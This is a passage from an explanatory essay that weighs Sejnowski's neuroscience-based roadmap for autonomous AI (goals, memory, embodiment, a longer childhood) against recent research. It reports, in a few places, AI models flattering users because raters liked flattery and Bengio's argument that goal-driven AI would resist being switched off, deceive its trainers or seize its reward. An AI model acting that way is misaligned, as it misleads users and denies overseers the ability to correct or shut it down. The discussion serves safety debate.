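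DeepSeek's method resembles dopamine learning in one respect. The model answers the same question several times, and training favors the answers that do better than average. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so before rescaling, a right answer is 0.75 better than expected and a wrong one is 0.25 worse. But every token in an answer gets the same credit, even mistakes in an answer that comes out right. The method lacks a V for each step, the feature Sejnowski wanted to borrow from the basal ganglia. Learning also normally ends before people use the model, while dopamine keeps changing a person's habits for life.

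Developers have added reward to training, which makes some behavior more likely but doesn't give the model an agenda. For example, a model that learned from human ratings may flatter its users because raters liked flattery, though no one asked it to. This lasting tendency can look like a goal, but it doesn't give the model anything to do when nobody is using it.

Agents get their goals from users. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, according to Fortune's "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (December 2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot that notices a cheap flight and books it decides when and how to act, but it is still working for the person who wanted the trip. Sejnowski's claim that models lack agendas "of their own" still holds, although it matters less in practice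 than it did when chatbots could only respond to questions.

An animal's goals come from its own needs. Sejnowski notes that the brain has several hundred specialized areas beneath the cortex that handle functions such as energy regulation, sleep and the response to stress. Some keep conditions in the body stable, and others shift them to a new level when circumstances change. These areas also help determine what counts as a reward. In an interview with the Salk Institute, he describes someone who bites into an apple, finds it sour and then values it less. A sweet apple would also be worth less to someone who had just eaten. In the equation, the state of the body affects r, whereas in an LLM's training r comes from the developer.

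Dopamine matters for acting on these needs as well as for learning about them. Rats without it will eat food placed in their mouths, and seem to enjoy it, but won't work to get any. This machinery is much older than language. In a 2025 lecture, summarized in the University of Washington's *How Subcortical Brain Areas Shape Our Decisions* (2025), Michele Basso pointed out that animals with no cerebral cortex can still combine information from different sources to make decisions. LLMs have language but none of these older systems. An agent could plug itself in when its battery is running low if its instructions mentioned the battery, but it has no equivalent of hunger.

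### Thinking without a prompt

Sejnowski has more recently complained that an LLM's activity stops when the dialogue ends, which is also relevant to goals. Eye On A.I.'s notes to his 2026 interview describe ChatGPT as "fundamentally empty when nobody is talking to it".

This is true of the model but less true of the systems that companies now build around it. Software can start a model every hour, or whenever an email arrives, and give it notes from its previous run. The model does nothing between runs, whereas a brain stays active even in sleep. For many purposes the gaps make no difference, since an assistant that checks the mail every minute is about as useful as one that checks it continuously.

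Sejnowski suggests that building self-generated activity into transformers would give them what AI researchers call System 2 capabilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. By the time he wrote this, reasoning models had been doing something like it for more than a year, using only the output loop. They can work on a problem for a long time with no further input, but their reasoning doesn't wander to problems nobody gave them. A model could easily run the loop forever without a task, but it would have no basis for preferring one line of thought to another, so continuous thought alone wouldn't supply goals.

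### Should AI have goals of its own?

Some researchers think this piece should stay missing. Yoshua Bengio, who helped introduce attention in 2014, and his colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with goals and the ability to act. Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A system that learns from reward may also learn to deceive the people who reward it, or to take control of the reward itself.

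Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. People could ask it how likely an action is to cause harm, and use the answer to block a more dangerous agent.

This conflicts directly with Sejnowski's idea of artificial general autonomy. He wants to copy the systems that keep an animal alive, and a drive to stay alive is one of Bengio's main worries.

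In a passage from his book, published as Built In's *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024), Sejnowski recommends caution about AI risk without alarm. He thinks it sensible to prepare for the worst cases but sees no need for a moratorium, partly because research would continue in other countries. He notes that AI experts rated the chance of catastrophe almost ten times as high as superforecasters (people with a good record of predicting events) did, and that both groups, lacking data, were relying on prior beliefs. In the Salk Institute interview he calls for rules, boundaries and treaties between countries.

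None of this answers Bengio's argument. Sejnowski is confident mainly because people have managed to control nuclear weapons and are adapting to the internet. That comparison works for AI as a tool that people might misuse, but it is weakest for the autonomous AI that Sejnowski proposes to build, because a bomb has no goals and doesn't resist being dismantled.

Bengio's plan also has a practical weakness, which is that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. LLMs only predicted text until developers made them into agents by adding instructions, tools and a loop. Leaving out goals therefore protects people only if everyone with access to the system keeps leaving them out, which would take the kind of rules and treaties Sejnowski recommends. Currently, most of the commercial value of agents comes from goals that users set, and a company can sell a very capable assistant without giving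 it any equivalent of hunger or a wish to survive.

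## Long-term memory, a body and a childhood

After goals, the next item on Sejnowski's list is long-term memory. In 2022 he compared LLMs to people who have lost the hippocampus, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. An LLM has only what it learned in training and what is in its current input, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. He expected the next generation of LLMs to have an equivalent of the hippocampus.

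### How the brain keeps new memories

Learning something new changes connections that may already hold older knowledge. In artificial networks, this can severely damage the older knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Many neuroscientists think the brain limits the problem by using two stores. The hippocampus records the day's events quickly, and the cortex builds up general knowledge slowly. Consolidation, much of which happens during sleep, turns recent events into lasting memories in the cortex.

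Sejnowski says that at night, area CA3 of the hippocampus, whose neurons are densely connected to each other, replays experiences from the day. The replay triggers sleep spindles, which are waves of 10 to 14 cycles per second that last one to two seconds. Spindles start in the thalamus and spread to the cortex, which sends signals back. Muller, Sejnowski and others found in 2016 that human spindles travel around the cortex in circles. Sejnowski thinks spindles coordinate which experiences enter long-term memory.

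Sleep extracts general patterns from the day's events and ties them to existing knowledge, according to Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) in *Language Models Need Sleep*, so the cortex doesn't receive an exact copy. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* that the brain can also replay remembered pieces in new combinations, which would give the cortex practice with situations the animal hasn't met.

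### Notes, retrieval and changes to the weights

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is allergic to peanuts. Developers have several ways to make that information available later.

| Method | What happens to the information | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Her sentence stays in the input for the rest of the conversation | No |
| Retrieval | Software searches a store of documents or past conversations and adds matching passages to the input | No |
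| Saved notes | The model writes "allergic to peanuts" in a file, which software adds to later inputs | No |
| Further training | The network changes until it can answer correctly without a reminder | Yes |

Only further training resembles consolidation in the cortex. An LLM with saved notes is more like a patient with amnesia who keeps a good notebook. The notes have to be well organized, though. Rao and colleagues point out that retrieval often finds passages that are on topic but misleading, and that models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long input.

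Anthropic has automated some of the organizing. On May 6, 2026, it announced a feature called "dreaming" for its Claude agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Between sessions, a scheduled process reviews the agents' past work and saved memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and rewrites the memories. Developers can check the changes before they take effect. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the legal AI company Harvey saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. Like sleep, dreaming is selective and happens offline, but it improves the model's notes without changing the model itself.

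Changing the weights without losing older knowledge is harder. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. A model that had really learned this should be able to explain how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid. By the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts when the researchers had taught each fact by repeating one statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

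How well the model retained a fact depended on how the researchers taught the facts that came afterward. How it had learned the original fact had no clear effect. After ten more facts, accuracy on the original one was 44% to 48% if the later facts were taught with varied examples, and 8% to 9% if they were taught as repeated statements. Some trace of a fact also remained after the model could no longer answer questions about it. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given to the statement itself.

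Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) found much less forgetting when they trained models in conditions closer to how a company would update them (*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*). They trained six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. Five of the six got better at answering questions about later news. On 13 general tests, each model's average score stayed within 0.01 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

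This is probably because 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in earlier collections, so the models were training on old material again along with the new. Replay may protect older memories in the brain in a similar way. Some losses don't show in the averages. On true-or-false questions about older events, the model that improved most went from wrong to right on 26% and from right to wrong on 9.3%.

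In January 2026, Fellous and colleagues wrote that attempts to introduce continual learning degrade what a model originally learned. That claim now looks too strong for large updates that mix old and new text, but it still fits the case Sejnowski had in mind, a model that learns from one experience after another.

Several researchers have borrowed the idea of sleep to deal with this. Behrouz and colleagues move new knowledge from fast-changing parts of a network into newly activated weights. The model then "dreams", meaning it writes its own practice material and trains on it. The original model correctly answered 31.9% of questions about a set of passages without access to them. After learning a single passage this way, the model reached 48.9%, and after learning 200 together, 46.2%. Without dreaming, the single-passage score was 35.7%. But an earlier method called SEAL, which also trains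 on material the model writes, scored 46.7%, so the rest of the sleep procedure added little on this test. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes an offline phase for text that no longer fits in the model's input. This phase moves the text into temporary weights, and the paper reports better reasoning about it.

Besides sleep, another approach is for a model to edit its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, November 2026) described a model with 27 billion weights that examined its mistakes and edited its weights without a training algorithm. It became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it hadn't seen, and its accuracy kept rising over eight sessions. Smaller models in one family either made no edits or damaged themselves. Improving a skill is different from remembering events, but the improvement did last beyond the session.

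Sejnowski's comparison with amnesia therefore still describes the weights of most models in use, but assistants with saved notes no longer start from scratch in every conversation. They have a rough equivalent of the hippocampus, but what it stores isn't routinely transferred to the weights, the equivalent of the cortex. This hardly matters for remembering a peanut allergy, and the user can also read and delete the note. It matters more for skills that people can't put into words, such as recognizing a bad weld by sight.

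### What text can teach about the senses

Sejnowski also wrote that LLMs lacked direct experience of the world. He noted that dictionaries define words with other words, so their definitions of "intelligence" and "consciousness" are circular. Sensorimotor grounding avoids this circularity by tying words to what a body senses and does. He suggested that grounding also helps children learn grammar from ordinary talk at home.

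He concedes, however, that text can provide some sensory knowledge indirectly, because it describes sensations. LLMs also learned grammar from text alone, so grounding can't be necessary for that. Grounding might still explain why children need so much less language than LLMs do. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one young child. The network matched a word to the correct one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a small amount of grounded experience can teach some words, although matching names to pictures is much simpler than holding a conversation.

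Leading models now accept images and sound, which answers much of the original complaint that they lacked senses. But processing recorded images and sound is different from acting and observing the result. Rao and colleagues give the example of choosing a ripe avocado, which a person does by pressing it gently and feeling it give. An LLM can write "This avocado is soft" from word associations alone. They argue that acting on the world teaches cause and effect and helps people reject ideas that violate basic physics.

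Experiments with robots can show how much text and pictures contribute. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a robot model called RT-2 on web text and images as well as robot movements. It succeeded in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which learned mainly from robot data. The comparison supports Sejnowski's concession, because indirect knowledge from the web nearly doubled the success rate, although the robot still needed examples of movement.

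### Why bodies are hard to control

Sejnowski thinks building a body as flexible as a person's is even harder than learning to talk. An arm can move in seven independent ways between the shoulder and the wrist. If each had only ten settings, the arm would have ten million possible postures. Many of them put the hand in the same place, so something has to choose among them. Reaching also shifts the body's weight, which the trunk and legs have to compensate for, and signals take time to travel to and from the muscles.

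Classical control sends all the information to one central controller, whereas animals distribute control across the nervous system and the body. Circuits in the spinal cord respond within milliseconds, and the cortex plans over much longer periods. Tendons and other springy tissue also help by absorbing bumps before any signal reaches the brain.

To show how fast and slow control can cooperate, Fellous and colleagues describe the reflex that keeps vision steady when the head turns. New glasses change how far the eyes need to move, so vision blurs at first. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, detects the blur and gradually adjusts the reflex. After enough practice, the reflex switches almost immediately when the person puts the glasses on or takes them off.

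Most robots, by contrast, have stiff bodies and a single control system. This makes the mathematics and safety easier to manage but wastes energy and limits how well they adapt. Fellous and colleagues doubt that models combining vision, language and action will be enough, because such models work in separate turns while a robot has to respond continuously. They suggest using learned networks for the higher levels of control and conventional controllers, which engineers can guarantee are safe, for the fast lower levels.

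In the same report, Sejnowski proposes starting with self-driving cars, which already have limited autonomy, before moving on to humanoid robots. Cars would be a good test of whether a system can cope with unpredictable people, but they would test much less of the control problem he describes, because a driver mainly steers, accelerates and brakes.

### The embodied Turing test

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) made a broader proposal in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, published in Nature Communications in 2023. Sejnowski was one of its 27 authors, but not one of the two lead authors. The paper extends Alan Turing's original test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. In the "embodied Turing test", an artificial animal passes if its behavior can't be told apart from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for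 instance, would have to build a dam, either as a robot or in a simulation.

Zador and colleagues recommended starting with worms and flies and working up to fish, rodents and primates, using recordings of real animals for comparison. They reasoned that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought only recently, so they expected the step from animal skills to human intelligence to be fairly small. They wrote that no AI system was close to passing the test.

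The test is useful for checking whether a model explains an animal's behavior, but it is stricter than robotics needs, since a machine could build an excellent dam without moving like a beaver. Fellous and colleagues don't report a system that has passed, and they say flexible, layered planning and control is still an unsolved problem in robotics. The lack of a body is therefore one of Sejnowski's stronger points if the goal is a machine that can look after itself in the physical world.

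### Curated data and uncertain environments

Sejnowski's sixth complaint was that LLMs depend on curated data and on programmers who keep improving them, while animals have to manage in surroundings that nobody prepared for them. Zador and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has learned to avoid crates falling from trucks but may also swerve to avoid an empty plastic bag, because it has no concept of a bag.

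AI models now do some of the curating, which weakens Sejnowski's point about programmers. Behrouz's model writes its own practice material, and O'Neill and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write their invented facts, training examples and test questions. People still chose the goals and decided what counted as success. Sejnowski's point about data largely stands, because curation is still valuable. In Öncel's study, 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered text worked about as well as 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly.

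### Would a longer childhood help?

A horse can walk soon after birth, while a human baby is helpless and takes many years to mature. Sejnowski sees an advantage in the delay, because the brain stays highly changeable while the child learns language. The areas of the cortex that first receive signals from the senses develop early, but the prefrontal cortex isn't mature until adulthood. Sejnowski says LLMs have a "truncated development" and may need a longer childhood to reach autonomy and "human levels of alignment".

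This combines a claim about learning with a claim about values. The evidence for the claim about learning is weak so far. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, research teams trained language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. Many teams tried presenting easier material first, but Alex Warstadt and the other organizers found that this mostly didn't help. The best models did well because of their design. But the teams mostly changed the order of the text, which is only a small part of what a childhood provides. Their models had no caregivers, and most had no equivalent of a cortex that matures area by area.

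There is better evidence that it matters when a model is taught values. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text and correct its behavior afterward. In the workshop report, the engineer Ali Minai calls this a "late veneer" and contrasts it with children, who learn values throughout their development. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested a related idea in 2023 by giving small models feedback about undesirable text during the main training. They found that this worked better than correcting bad behavior after the models had learned it.

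Korbak's result supports starting early, but that doesn't require a long childhood or a body. It is also unclear whether a human upbringing would have the same effect on an AI. Children start with evolved social instincts, such as a desire for approval, that help them learn from parents and friends. Even with these instincts and some twenty years of development, some people become dangerous, so "human levels of alignment" might be too low a standard for a system that could act in millions of places at once.

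### Learning from nature

Sejnowski wrote in 2022 that LLMs were at the stage aviation had reached with the Wright brothers. The first airplane proved that powered flight was possible, but its controls were poor, and engineers improved them through years of crashes. He argues that AI developers can make improvements faster by studying brains, which evolution has tested for hundreds of millions of years.

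His critics can also use the analogy, because airplanes fly with propellers or jets instead of flapping their wings. But the Wrights did learn from birds. Watching how birds twist their wingtips helped them work out how to keep a plane balanced, so they borrowed a solution to a specific problem without copying the whole animal. The neuroscientist Blake Richards makes a similar point in the workshop report. Birds and airplanes both have to deal with lift and friction, and brains and AI both have to work out which of their internal changes led to success.

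Sejnowski's road map is more convincing about the problems machines must solve than about the brain parts they need to solve them. A machine that looks after itself for years will need to remember what happened to it, but it could do so without a hippocampus or sleep spindles. Öncel's models kept most of their old knowledge because old pages happened to be mixed in with the new ones. Although neuroscience can explain why that mixture helps, engineers can produce it with a web crawler.

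AI has also advanced in a different order from the one the embodied Turing test implied. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in "The Mathocalypse" the same month. The result implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is computationally intractable. The model that proved it had no body and no hippocampus. In January 2026 Sejnowski was still describing the reasoning of LLMs as "rudimentary", a description that is no longer tenable. Fellous and colleagues' hypothesis that general intelligence requires a body is also harder to defend, unless intelligence includes surviving in a changing environment.

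### Other researchers' lists

Rao and colleagues propose adding actions, compositional structure and episodic memory (memory for particular events) to current models. Compositional structure means building large tasks from smaller reusable ones. For example, someone who knows how to drive to the grocery store can use most of the same steps to visit a friend. In their design, one set of networks predicts what will happen next and another chooses actions. The system compares its predictions with the results, which should help it detect when it has made something up.

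Their list of three additions overlaps with Sejnowski's on memory and action but leaves out a childhood and goals of the system's own. They want AI to be safer and easier to understand, while Sejnowski's list is meant to make it autonomous. Some of their evidence is already dated, because they cite failures on puzzles and long plans by models from 2025 and earlier, and later systems may do better without the proposed structure.

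In the workshop report, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan treats human-like AI as a separate target from today's systems. He thinks it needs continual learning, some form of body, and the ability to simulate outcomes internally without putting them into words. He expects such systems by the mid-2030s and warns that they would pursue their own goals. Minai's list is closer to Sejnowski's and includes drives, emotions and lifelong learning. The agreement is some evidence that memory and interaction with the world matter, but all three contributed to the same report, so they didn't reach their views independently.

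Memory may also make AI harder to keep safe, depending on where developers store it. Rao and colleagues want a model to replay stored episodes during an offline "sleep" phase and keep updating its knowledge. A company can test a model before release, but if the weights then change every night, users will soon have a model that nobody has tested. Saved notes can also change a model's behavior, but people can at least read them.
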